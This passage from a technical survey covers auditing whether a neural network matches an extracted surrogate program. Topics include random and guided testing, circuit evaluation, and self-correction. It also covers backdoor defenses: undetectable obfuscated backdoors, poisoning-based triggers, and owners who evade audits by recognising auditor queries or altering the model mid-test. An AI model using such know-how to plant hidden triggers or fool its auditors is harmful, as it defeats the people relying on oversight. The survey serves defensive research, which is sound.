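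The result for lightly altered text could not have been predicted from the general bounds. If each token has an independent 15% chance of replacement, fewer than 1% of 32-token sequences stay unchanged. The total variation distance from clean text is then probably close to 1, which is too large for the bounds to give a useful guarantee. Repeating the measurement on the altered text was far more informative than applying the bounds.

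The failure on random tokens is weaker evidence against the autoencoder than it looks. If the tokens are independent and uniformly random, no model can have a lower expected loss than uniform guessing. A valid upper limit on the model's loss therefore can't be informative by this definition, even if the autoencoder reconstructs every activation perfectly. Testing whether the surrogate fails on such text would require measuring how much the reconstruction changes the loss, or how often the surrogate's predictions match the model's.

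Other evidence on how well autoencoders handle new inputs is mixed. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a toy example in which the training data contain concept A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The autoencoders failed to reconstruct the missing combination, even with full supervision. In image models, however, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that autoencoders with a fixed number of active features reconstruct unfamiliar data well.

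## Disagreements that random tests miss

Random comparison puts a bound on how often N and P disagree, but it doesn't show where they disagree. Inputs that the auditor's sampling almost never produces may be common in use. Someone may also have deliberately placed disagreements on such inputs.

### Searching with the hidden states

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav found many unplanned disagreements. They used Angluin's L* algorithm, which builds an automaton by asking whether the target accepts particular strings and whether a proposed automaton is equivalent to the target. Running the network answers the first question. The second, called an equivalence query, is almost always infeasible to answer in practice, according to *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025).

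Weiss and her colleagues replaced the equivalence query with a search guided by the network's hidden states. Like Omlin and Giles, they group hidden states into regions to build a second, rougher automaton. They then follow the two automata side by side, shortest strings first, and look for two kinds of conflict:

- The network and the L* automaton classify a string differently. L* uses this counterexample to build a better automaton.
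- Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the L* automaton. That automaton has no redundant states, so some ending must make it accept one string and reject the other. The researchers add this ending to both strings and run the network on them. If the network contradicts the L* automaton, they have a counterexample. If not, the region contains hidden states that behave differently, and they split it.

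They compared this with random search on two recurrent networks, a GRU and an LSTM, trained to recognise balanced parentheses scattered among lowercase letters. Both networks classified all of their roughly 44,700 training strings correctly, including strings nested 11 deep. Each extraction had a limit of 400 seconds. The random search tried up to 1,000 strings of each length, starting with the shortest.

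| Network | Search | Nesting depth the automaton handled | Agreement with the network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Guided | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Guided | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random | 3 | 94.19% |

L* learned about one more level of nesting from each counterexample. On the GRU, the guided search took at most 11 seconds to find each one. The random search took 33 seconds to find its second and never found a third.

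A random ten-character string of letters and parentheses, drawn from 26 letters and two parentheses, is balanced and nested at least three deep about once in three million draws. An automaton that handles only two levels therefore matches the GRU almost perfectly on such strings, and a certificate for that distribution would be correct. But the same automaton disagrees with the GRU on 12.88% of the training strings, so 22 random draws from the training set would have found a disagreement with 95% probability. Much of the advantage of guided search in this experiment came from the poor choice of distribution for random search.

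That doesn't explain everything the guided search found, which included an unbalanced string that the GRU wrongly accepts despite its perfect record in training. Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. In less than two seconds, the guided search found that this network accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign, and it soon found "5x.nem" and "2hs.net" too. In 400 seconds, random search found no counterexample beyond the one the researchers had supplied. As a surrogate for the network, the intended email rule would have matched it on every test string but been wrong about all three of these.

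A counterexample from the guided search is always genuine, because the researchers check it on the network. But if the search finds none, that proves nothing about untested strings. As in Omlin and Giles's method, one hidden state represents its whole region, so the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network.

In one of 54 extractions from networks trained on randomly generated automata, the search accepted an automaton with two states for a task that needed five. The three automata in that batch matched their networks on an average of 93% of random ten-symbol strings, so 42 random strings would have revealed a disagreement in the worst of them with at least 95% probability. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a finer division of the hidden states when sampling shows that an automaton is too simple. An auditor should use both the search and random tests,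 since each finds disagreements that the other misses.

### Automata from transformers

A transformer carries no hidden state from one symbol to the next, so extracting an automaton requires a substitute. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) uses the model's internal representation of the text so far and simulates the transitions between these representations. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) apply the guided search directly to the activations just before the output. They extract Moore machines, automata that give a label in every state instead of just accepting or rejecting.

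One study trained one-layer transformers on strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100, with three runs for each of seven tasks. For three of the tasks, the extracted machines matched the transformers at all of the last ten positions of the test strings.

For parity, the search ended in under a quarter of a second in two of the three runs and returned the correct two-state machine. But the transformers had learned parity only for short strings and made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. On the last ten positions, the extracted machines matched the transformers 49.6% of the time across the three runs, which is no better than guessing. The search had presumably visited every region before it reached strings long enough for the transformers to make mistakes.

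Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method finds the right machine whenever the transformer has learned the language, which is a form of completeness. The parity runs show that the method is not sound, because it can also accept a machine that is wrong on half of the later positions in long strings. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) describes a similar problem in learning automata that characterise software bugs. The search sometimes missed an existing counterexample, and the algorithm accepted a model that was too small.

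Extraction worked better on transformers trained only on strings that belong to the language. For the language of strings containing only 1s, these transformers got none of the last ten positions right, but the extracted machines matched the transformers' predictions on all ten. The machines showed that the transformers had never learned to reject a string containing a 0.

### Circuits that fail on particular prompts

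Averages can hide disagreements even when the auditor samples from the right distribution. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst failures of three published circuits. One completes a sentence with the name of the recipient (the indirect object task), one predicts the next parameter in a Python docstring, and one completes the end year of an event so that it falls after the start year. For each circuit, they paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others that supplied replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. They measured disagreement by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more.

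| Circuit | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The worst cases look like ordinary prompts. Given "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the full model predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit predicted "them". In seven of the ten worst docstring cases, the replacement activations came from a single prompt with a parameter called "file", and the circuit usually predicted "file". The later-year circuit was much more robust, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

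Pairing any prompt with any other is a harsh test. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let paired indirect-object prompts differ only in the names they contained, the average divergence fell to 0.59, but the largest divergence was still more than 15 standard deviations above that average.

The researchers suspect that the indirect object circuit leaves out components that respond to romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. The ten worst cases alone are weak evidence for this, because they involve only six different prompts and four of the ten mention a basketball. The researchers also report other evidence.

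The largest divergence in a random sample can also be smaller than the largest possible one. They calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough for an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, but this doesn't bound the divergence in the worst 1% of cases. Their million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so they conservatively count the pairs as only 1,000 samples. A kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the task would be missing from 1,000 random prompts 37% of the time.

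Random tests can also miss disagreements on inputs the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 indirect-object prompts and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. They then tested four circuits, replacing everything outside each circuit with average activations. The circuits matched the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

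The best-known of these circuits, which researchers had worked out by hand, matched 99.5% of the model's right answers and 15.2% of its wrong ones. The circuit's overall agreement with the model is therefore about 98.8%, but about 60% of the disagreements come from the 0.9% of prompts that the model gets wrong. A random test of 100 prompts would include fewer than one such prompt on average.

An auditor can correct for this by sampling the model's mistakes separately. If the circuit matches the model on all 59 randomly chosen mistakes, the disagreement rate among mistakes is below 5% with 95% confidence. Finding 59 mistakes takes about 6,700 runs of the model, but the circuit only needs to run on those 59.

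Zhang and colleagues also restored some of the attention heads that the hand-made circuit leaves out, each at particular positions in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% where the model was wrong and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% where it was right. The larger circuit newly matched the model on 137 prompts and stopped matching it on 106, so agreement averaged over all prompts rose by only 0.12 percentage points and barely reflected the improvement on the model's mistakes.

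Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced that information with what the heads would carry if the object were a snack, the larger circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. This supports the earlier suspicion that the object influences the model's choice through components outside the original circuit, but it doesn't show that romance plays any role.

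One automatically discovered docstring circuit matched the model slightly more often on its mistakes (69.4%) than on its right answers (65.6%). On other tasks, circuits match mistakes less often, partly because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a small error in the circuit can then change the result. But on the indirect object task, the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes and right answers for which the two candidate answers were equally close to each other.

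An auditor must also test the exact circuit the researcher reported. In some evaluations, a component in the circuit keeps all its outgoing connections, including those the discovery method removed. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

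### Who moves first

In all these cases, nobody had tried to hide a disagreement. Now suppose N's owner wants N to pass as a match for P while giving different answers on certain inputs. How much a test can prove depends on whether the owner must finalise N before learning the test inputs.

If the auditor publishes the inputs first, passing the test is no evidence that N matches P. In the 20-bit domain, the owner could make N copy P on the 3,067 published inputs and give the opposite answer on the other 99.7% of the domain, and N would pass every time. Publishing the seed of the random number generator has the same effect, because the owner can use it to reproduce the inputs. Reusing inputs that the owner saw in an earlier audit does too.

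The sampling bound holds even if the owner is dishonest, provided the owner must fix N before the auditor draws random inputs in secret. The set of disagreements is then already fixed, so each input lands in it with probability equal to the disagreement rate, wherever the owner has placed the disagreements.

The owner can still make the set of inputs where the program and network disagree smaller than the tolerance. With a 17-bit trigger instead of a 10-bit one, the disagreement rate is 1/131,072, and 3,067 random samples have only a 2.3% chance of including a disagreement. This hardly matters if future inputs are also random, but it matters if someone knows the trigger. A lender could build a network that approves anyone who reports an income of exactly 31,417, then tell a few friends. Their applications would not come from the distribution the auditor tested, so the certificate doesn't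 cover them. Protecting against this requires checking the network's answers when they are used.

In the extreme case, N and P disagree on a single input. If the inputs are 20 bits long, 3,067 random samples have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. Testing inputs in random order without repeats takes 996,148 queries to reach a 95% chance. Testing all 1,048,576 inputs takes less than 18 minutes at 1,000 queries per second.

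With 256 bits there are about 10⁷⁷ inputs. A computer that had made 10¹⁸ queries every second since the Big Bang would have had less than one chance in 10⁴¹ of finding the one input on which the program and the network disagree. Someone who already knows that input needs only one query. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, finding such an input can be infeasible for any efficient query strategy. A certificate based on 3,067 samples with no disagreement is true for both 20-bit and 256-bit inputs, since the disagreement rate is far below 1/1,024. But checking every input to remove the remaining doubt is feasible only in the 20-bit case.

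The auditor must also hide which queries are tests. An owner who runs N as an online service and recognises the auditor's account could answer the auditor's queries with P and everyone else's with N.

### When the answers change during the test

An owner who controls the service could also alter N between queries. In *Property Testing with Online Adversaries*, Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues (2023) study a model of this problem that Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma proposed. After each answer, an adversary who has seen all the queries so far may change or erase up to t of the function's values. One motivating example was someone who must release data under a subpoena while trying to cover up fraud.

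The linearity test fails even if t is 1. After the auditor queries N at x and y, the adversary knows that x + y is likely to come next and can change the answer there to N(x) + N(y). Every round then passes, however far N is from linear. Changing the order of the queries doesn't help, because any two of the three inputs determine the third. The auditor could query many random inputs before querying the sum of two of them, but each new input adds only one new sum for each earlier input, and the adversary can tamper with all the new sums if there are no more than t of them. A tester that relies on such triples therefore needs a number of queries at least proportional to t.

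Longer sums solve the problem. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues draw 2k random inputs and query N at each, then secretly choose k of them and query N at their sum. With k = 10, there are 184,756 ways to choose the inputs to add. An adversary who can change 100 values per query has made at most 2,000 changes after the first 20 queries, so if the domain is large, the chance that it has changed N's value at the chosen sum is about 1%.

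Repeating this test takes on the order of log t + 1/ε queries, which is the best possible up to a constant. The log t term is necessary because q queried inputs have at most 2^q subset sums. If t is at least 2^q, the adversary can erase every sum the auditor hasn't already queried. Any new input the auditor can read is then linearly independent of the earlier ones, so some linear function fits all the answers, whatever they are.

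Direct comparison with P is more robust because one random query doesn't help predict the next. In the 256-bit version of the ten-bit trigger, N and P disagree on 2²⁴⁶ inputs, so even a trillion changes per query would not noticeably affect the 3,067-sample test.

The 20-bit version has only 1,024 disagreements, so an adversary who repairs one after every query removes them all in 1,024 queries. The auditor has about a 39% chance of finding one before then, compared with 95% if N stays fixed. Further queries can't find any, because N now matches P everywhere. If the adversary repairs 20 per query, the chance falls to 2.5%. Arora and colleagues prove a similar general limit for linearity, which no method can test if t, the number of changes per query, exceeds 20ε²·2ⁿ. For 20 bits and ε = 1/1,024, that threshold is exactly 20.

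Testing for polynomials of higher degree is harder because the standard test queries a larger and more predictable pattern of inputs. Kelman, Meir and Zheng (2026), in *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes with an Online Adversary*, first choose a random subspace, which for bits is the set of all sums of a few random strings. They then query random points inside it and check whether any polynomial of degree d fits the answers. The subspace has too many points for the adversary to tamper with more than a small fraction, but it is small enough that the number of queries doesn't depend on n.

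For a constant ε, their test needs on the order of ((log t)/d)^d queries, where the constant factor may depend on d. The best earlier method needed about (log t)^(3d). For degree d = 2 and t = 1 million changes per query, these formulas give roughly 100 and 64 million queries if we ignore the constants. *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* (2025) extends the work on linearity to functions between groups, such as the integers under addition modulo a fixed number.

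Some properties become impossible to test when an adversary can erase a value after each query. Suppose a lender claims that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, and the scores in order of income are 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on. Every violation is a pair of neighbouring scores, so whenever the auditor queries one score in a pair, the adversary can erase the other. Kalemaj and colleagues proved that with one erasure per query, no number of queries is enough to test whether a list is sorted. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues showed that testing becomes possible again if the adversary erases values less often, or if the auditor can submit two queries at once and receive both answers before the adversary acts.

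The limit of t changes per query suits a large database better than a neural network, because the network's owner can replace the whole model with P as soon as the first query arrives. No black-box test can then detect how N behaved before the replacement. An auditor with a private copy of the weights avoids this problem, because nobody else can change that copy during the test. The auditor must still verify that the service later runs the same weights.

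## Checking or correcting single answers in use

A hidden disagreement between the network and the extracted program does harm only when someone relies on the network's answer to an affected input. A user who can't find those inputs in advance can still compute each answer in a way that avoids the fault, or flag suspicious inputs as they arrive.

### Replacing one question with two random ones

Any linear function L on bit strings satisfies L(x) = L(x + r) + L(r), because adding r twice without carrying cancels it out. So instead of asking N about x, the user can draw a random string r and compute

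N(x + r) + N(r).

Each of these two queries, taken on its own, is a uniformly random input, whatever x is. If N disagrees with L on a fraction δ of inputs, the sum is therefore wrong with probability at most 2δ, even if N always gives the wrong answer on x. Computer scientists call this technique self-correction.

In the 20-bit example, suppose x starts with ten 1s, so N(x) is wrong. N(r) is wrong only if r starts with ten 1s, and N(x + r) is wrong only if r starts with ten 0s. These can't both happen, so the sum is wrong with probability 2/1,024, or 1/512. The majority answer from three random strings, using six queries, is wrong about once in 87,000 times. With five strings, it is wrong about once in 13 million times.

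The user can also draw three strings once and use them for every input. The corrected answers then match P on all 1,048,576 inputs if the three strings start with different ten-bit patterns and none of these patterns is ten 1s. The draw meets both conditions 99.4% of the time. N itself still gives the wrong answer on the same 1,024 inputs, so a certificate must specify that it covers the corrected procedure, and it doesn't protect anyone who queries N directly.

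Self-correction also works with a much worse network. After 29 random comparisons without a disagreement, an auditor can be 95% confident that N and P disagree on at most 10% of inputs. If that bound holds, each vote is wrong at most 20% of the time. For each answer, a majority of 63 votes is then wrong with a probability of less than one in a million, and collecting those votes takes 126 queries.

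As with random comparison, the random strings must stay secret until N is fixed. An owner who runs N as a service could also add the two queries to recover x, then change the second answer. The user therefore needs a private copy of N, or two copies whose operators don't communicate.

Some correction formulas protect only against random errors. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe a program that adds and subtracts modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user draws a random u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The three calls are all correct about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many values of u gives the right sum. But the call that computes x + u always has x as an input, so an adversary could defeat the method by corrupting every sum that begins with x. Computing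 N(x + r, y + s) − N(r, s) for random r and s avoids this, because each query is then a random pair.

### Two points on a line

Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to protect people who buy models from developers they don't trust. They imagine a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns. The model is 90% accurate, but its developer can get any return approved by making a small secret change to it, perhaps in how the address is written. Cryptographers had already shown that such a backdoor may be undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues try to remove backdoors without detecting them, which they compare to washing germs off your hands without having to find them.

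Like the linearity test, the formula for bits doesn't carry over directly to real numbers. Suppose the inputs are spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, and x lies near the surface. A random point u almost certainly has a length close to 1 and is nearly at right angles to x. The point x − u then has a length of about 1.4, so it falls outside the ball, where the network's accuracy is unknown. Even when x − u is inside the ball, its distribution depends on x, so an attacker who targets x can corrupt the network's answers where x − u tends to fall. Randomized smoothing, a standard defence that averages the network's answers near x, is similarly vulnerable because the attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x without noticeably lowering the network's average accuracy.

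Their solution is to query two points on a line through x, chosen so that each is uniformly distributed over the region. The region must be bounded and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. With n input variables, the procedure is:

1. Draw a point x₁ uniformly from the region.
2. Draw a line from x through x₁ to the boundary, and let t be its length.
3. Draw a random number U between 0 and 1, and choose x₂ on the same line at a distance of t·U^(1/n) from x.
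4. Query the network at x₁ and x₂, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x.

The exponent 1/n makes x₂ uniform because the part of a narrow cone within distance r of its tip has a volume proportional to rⁿ. Choosing x₂ evenly along the line would put it in the half nearer the tip with probability 1/2. In a 100-dimensional ball, a uniformly random point is within half the radius of the centre with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

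If x₁ and x₂ are at distances r₁ and r₂ from x and the network's answers are y₁ and y₂, the estimate for x is

(r₁y₂ − r₂y₁)/(r₁ − r₂).

For a linear function, with or without a constant term, this equals the value at x. The user repeats the procedure and takes the median of the estimates, because a minority of corrupted estimates can't move the median far.

However, this method magnifies small errors in the answers. In 100 dimensions, half of all points chosen this way lie between 98.6% and 99.7% of the way to the boundary. The two points are often only about 1% of the line's length apart, so extending the line back to x magnifies errors roughly a hundredfold. In general, the magnification is proportional to the number of dimensions, n.

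The theorem assumes that the true labels are within δ/(20n) of some linear function on at least 99% of inputs, and that the network is within the same distance of the labels on at least 99%. For every x, the corrected answer is then within δ of the linear function, except with probability at most 4e⁻ˢ, and takes up to 640s queries. With n = 100 input variables and δ = 0.1, the network must be within 0.00005 of the labels on at least 99% of inputs. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a million takes up to 10,240 queries per answer, regardless of the number of variables. With 100 variables, an ordinary linear fit needs only a few hundred labelled examples, so correction makes sense mainly when labels are scarce.

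An attacker can still move the answer anywhere within δ of the right value, which matters if someone compares the answer with a cut-off such as a minimum credit score. Rounding the answer to a coarse grid with a random offset limits this influence. With a grid spacing of 100δ, the attacker can change the rounded answer only about 1% of the time, but the error may be about a hundred times larger.

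A refined version estimates the attacker's influence by comparing the network's answers with fresh true labels, then subtracts that estimate. If the label noise is symmetric and the attacker doesn't control it, the corrected answers are right on average at every x. The theorem also guarantees that an error of δ/n grows only to δ/n^(1/10) when n is large enough, but with the paper's sample size this guarantee requires more than about 10⁵¹ input variables.

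For a polynomial of degree d, the same method uses d + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through the answers. The number of queries still doesn't depend on n, but the network's ordinary errors must be below δ/(4·(80nd²)^d). For a quadratic in 20 variables, an answer accurate to 0.1 requires ordinary errors below about six ten-billionths.

Much of this growth is unavoidable for a method that can only query the network. In a 100-dimensional ball, the polynomial (1 − |x|²)² equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.01 on more than 99% of the ball, so a network that always outputs 0 matches it closely on almost all of it. Querying that network cannot reveal whether the right answer at the centre is 0 or 1.

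Arora and colleagues had earlier used self-correction inside their test for low-degree polynomials. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the approximate version of that test requires the function to be close to a polynomial at every point, which rules out a backdoor from the start.

### What has to be true of the right answers

None of these guarantees depends on how the network works inside. The network must be accurate on average, which the user can check with random labelled examples. The security assumption is that the true labels nearly follow a known form, such as a linear function or low-degree polynomial, and that the attacker does not control them.

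If the true labels contain an exception, self-correction removes it. Suppose the ten-bit trigger in the 20-bit example were an intended rule. The corrected answers would still follow P, so they would be wrong on those 1,024 inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues promise a "canonical" answer, meaning one that is accurate on average and nearly the same whichever accurate network the attacker supplies. Such an answer can still be consistently wrong for a small group of people.

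For functions on bits, another method produces an entire clean model. It treats the true function as a weighted sum of parities and requires every nonzero weight to have a size of at least τ. If the network is accurate enough, writing its function as the same kind of sum gives weights within τ/3 of the true ones. Parities in the true function then have weights of size at least 2τ/3, while all other parities have weights of size at most τ/3. A search for parities with weights of size at least τ/2 therefore returns the same list for every sufficiently accurate network. The user keeps this list, discards the network and estimates the weights again from true labels.

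The result is a formula with at most 4/τ² parities, so removing a backdoor this way also extracts a program. If P is the true function in the 20-bit example, it has a single weight of 1, and the theorem applies as long as the network is wrong on at most 1/144 of inputs. N is wrong on far fewer, so the method would return P. A decision tree of depth 5 can have weights as small as 1/16, which lowers the permitted error rate to 1/36,864.

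Access to the network can make this much faster than learning from scratch. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function that depends on an unknown set of log₂ n out of n bits from random examples alone. The method of Goldwasser and colleagues can learn all of these functions in polynomial time if it can query a sufficiently accurate network.

All of their methods assume a particular input distribution, usually a uniform one. They show that no black-box method can work for every distribution and take substantially less work than training a new model. If the supplied network is perfect, querying it is the same as asking for true labels. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that such queries don't help a learner that must cope with every distribution. The learner can draw a large labelled sample and treat it as the entire input distribution. It then already has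 the label for every input that matters and can answer its own queries. This argument doesn't apply to methods designed for uniform inputs, because a sample covers only a tiny part of a large domain. But real loan applications are not uniformly distributed, so a bank can't assume that these methods will protect it.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender who can read a function's full description can recognise a bad input when it arrives. They define a game for a known class of functions:

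1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from the class.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class, f*, that differs from f at x* but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

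The attacker must choose f before learning x*. An attacker who already knew this trigger could let f output 1 only at x*, let f* output 1 only at some other random string, and have both output 0 everywhere else. The defender would always see a function with one special string and an input unrelated to it, and could only guess. Because of this rule, the result covers a developer who wants to be able to get any randomly chosen tax return approved, but not a lender who picks one convenient income as the trigger.

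The defender's best chance of winning depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number d of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε. They also prove that no defender can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, or more than 1/2 when that formula gives less, since guessing always wins half the time. The probability of winning therefore approaches 1 only if ε shrinks faster than 1/d, written ε = o(1/d).

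For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the theorem guarantees 95% confidence if f and f* disagree on no more than one input in 300 million. If the attacker may change the function on more than about one input in ten million, no defender can guarantee 95%. This defence works best against rare backdoors, which random comparison is least likely to find.

The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function it received, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the answer at the suspicious input. At most a fifth of samples of this size contain an input on which f and f* differ, so the new function usually resembles f. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the received function's answer. The strategy fails if 1/(5ε) examples are too few to learn from, which depends on the VC dimension.

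### Hidden changes in circuits and visible ones in trees

If a class has an efficient learning algorithm, the same strategy gives an efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues also show that an efficient defence can exist without efficient learning. Their example is a class of random functions, each with one exception written openly in its description. Nobody can learn these functions efficiently, but the defender only has to check whether the input is the listed exception.

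Polynomial-size Boolean circuits provably have no efficient defence, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The altered version contains a modified key that works everywhere except at x*, and the opposite of the right answer at x*. The attacker then scrambles the original and altered circuits with an indistinguishability obfuscator, which makes efficient circuits with identical behaviour impossible to tell apart in any reasonable time. Even given x* and the whole circuit, an efficient defender can do essentially no better than guess whether the circuit was altered. A defender who also had the original key could compute the right answer at x* and see the change immediately.

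Decision trees on uniformly random bits are much easier to defend. The defender follows the input to its leaf and counts the k different bits tested on the way. A random input reaches that leaf with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The defender rejects the input if this probability is at most δ/s, where s is the maximum number of leaves and δ is the permitted chance of error.

This works because f and f* each give a constant answer within a leaf, so if they disagree on x*, they disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both trees. Such inputs can make up at most ε of all inputs, so x* must be in a deep leaf of at least one tree. The attacker chose f before learning x*, so x* is unlikely to be in a deep leaf of f and is probably in a deep leaf of f*. The proof requires ε to be below δ²/s², but the check takes no longer than evaluating the tree once.

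In the 20-bit example, suppose the five parity bits are all among the last ten. We can write N as a tree with 352 leaves that tests the first ten bits in order until it finds a 0, and then computes the parity. With δ = 5%, the defender rejects inputs that pass through at least 13 tests. That catches all 1,024 disagreements, each of which takes 15 tests, but it also rejects 7,168 inputs on which N and P agree. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the defender will catch every disagreement here, because N's disagreement rate is far above the theorem's limit. The defender catches them all because any tree for N must test all 15 bits on those 1,024 inputs.

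Christiano and colleagues call such a check mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answer. They also give an example, found by Thomas Read, that shows how hard such checks can be in other cases. Two logical formulas on n bits differ on a single input, but every gate in the altered formula receives each combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that looks for unusual values at individual gates would therefore not detect that input.

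Monitors for neural networks face a similar risk. *TrustVLA* (2026) describes a defence that examines a robot-control model's hidden states on every camera frame and tries to locate the trigger in the image only if it flags the frame as risky. This limits the extra computation during normal operation, but such a monitor works only if the trigger leaves a recognisable trace in the hidden states.

### Backdoors that enter through training data

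The attacker in the circuit construction chooses the whole function. Many attackers can only add examples to the training data, and Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that they can hide much less. Suppose a secret rule determines which inputs are triggers and influences training only through the labels of the added examples. If training installs the backdoor, the model responds differently to new triggers than to ordinary inputs, so the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule to the same accuracy. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, attackers can't install it efficiently in this way.

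Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to recover the rule rose together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance level.

The defender still needs representative triggers with correct labels, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply them. In the 20-bit example, one trigger is enough if the auditor knows that the rule is a single fixed pattern. The auditor flips each of the trigger's 20 bits in turn and compares N with P. The ten flips that remove the disagreement reveal the pattern. Finding a trigger by comparing N and P on random inputs takes 1,024 queries on average.

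Another option is to remove triggers from the input without identifying them. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) does this for models that write Verilog, a language for describing hardware. The defence reduces each request to the hardware's essential functions, which removes nonsense words such as "cf" and unnecessary mentions of "security". When every test request contained a trigger, attacks succeeded about 89% of the time without a defence. With this defence, they succeeded 2.16% of the time on one benchmark and 1.39% on another, compared with 23.93% and 11.90% for the best competing defences. A trigger that was part of the required functionality would presumably survive.

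### When running the surrogate is enough

A user who has P can run both programs on each input in use and withhold the answer if their outputs differ. This catches every disagreement on those inputs, without assumptions about structure, distribution or how the attacker chose the trigger. It usually adds little computation. It would also defeat the obfuscated circuit, with the original function and its key serving as P.

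If the user would always accept P's answer when P and N differ, there is no need to run N. Running both is useful when the user wouldn't automatically accept either answer. For example, a bank could have a member of staff review loan applications on which P and N disagree. With a disagreement rate of 1/1,024, staff would review about one in a thousand applications from the tested distribution, but someone who knew the trigger could cause disagreements at will.

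Comparing answers can't reveal a fault that P shares with the network. A surrogate extracted from a network with a backdoor may reproduce the backdoor, and the two would then agree on the trigger. Someone reading a short program might notice a strange rule about ten leading 1s, but would be less likely to find it among thousands of lines. The comparison is also less useful when P covers only part of the network or is much less accurate than the network at the task.

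Self-correction doesn't need P, but the structure that makes it possible often makes P easy to extract. In the 20-bit example, self-correction with three votes takes six queries per answer, while 21 queries can extract the parity with about 98% reliability. Extraction therefore takes fewer queries in total for four or more answers.

Self-correction has a clearer advantage when people know a function's structure but have no fast program for it. It requires a property that *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) calls random self-reducibility, which means that the value at any input is easy to compute from the values at one or more random inputs. The permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but without the minus signs, has this property. No known algorithm computes large permanents efficiently, so there may be no practical P to run. For a 30×30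 matrix A, with arithmetic modulo a prime above 31, the user draws a random matrix R and queries the network at A + R, A + 2R, and so on up to A + 31R. Each of these matrices is uniformly random, and the permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most 30, so 31 correct answers determine its value at A. A network that was right on 99% of random matrices would give a correct estimate at least 69% of the time, and a majority vote over estimates from repeated draws of R would make errors rare.

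People have usually had to find such relations by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) presents Bitween, a tool that runs a program on random values, uses regression to look for relations between the outputs, and tries to verify them formally. One version uses language models to suggest new kinds of related inputs. If a relation was inferred only from the network's own outputs, the user still needs a reason to believe that the correct answers satisfy it too.

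## Proving agreement on every input of a stated domain

Nobody can test every input when the inputs are 200 bits long or real numbers, so a certificate that allows no exceptions needs an argument that covers many inputs at once. That argument has to use the weights of the network N, unless the auditor already knows that N has a special form, such as a low-degree polynomial.

### Asking a solver for a disagreement

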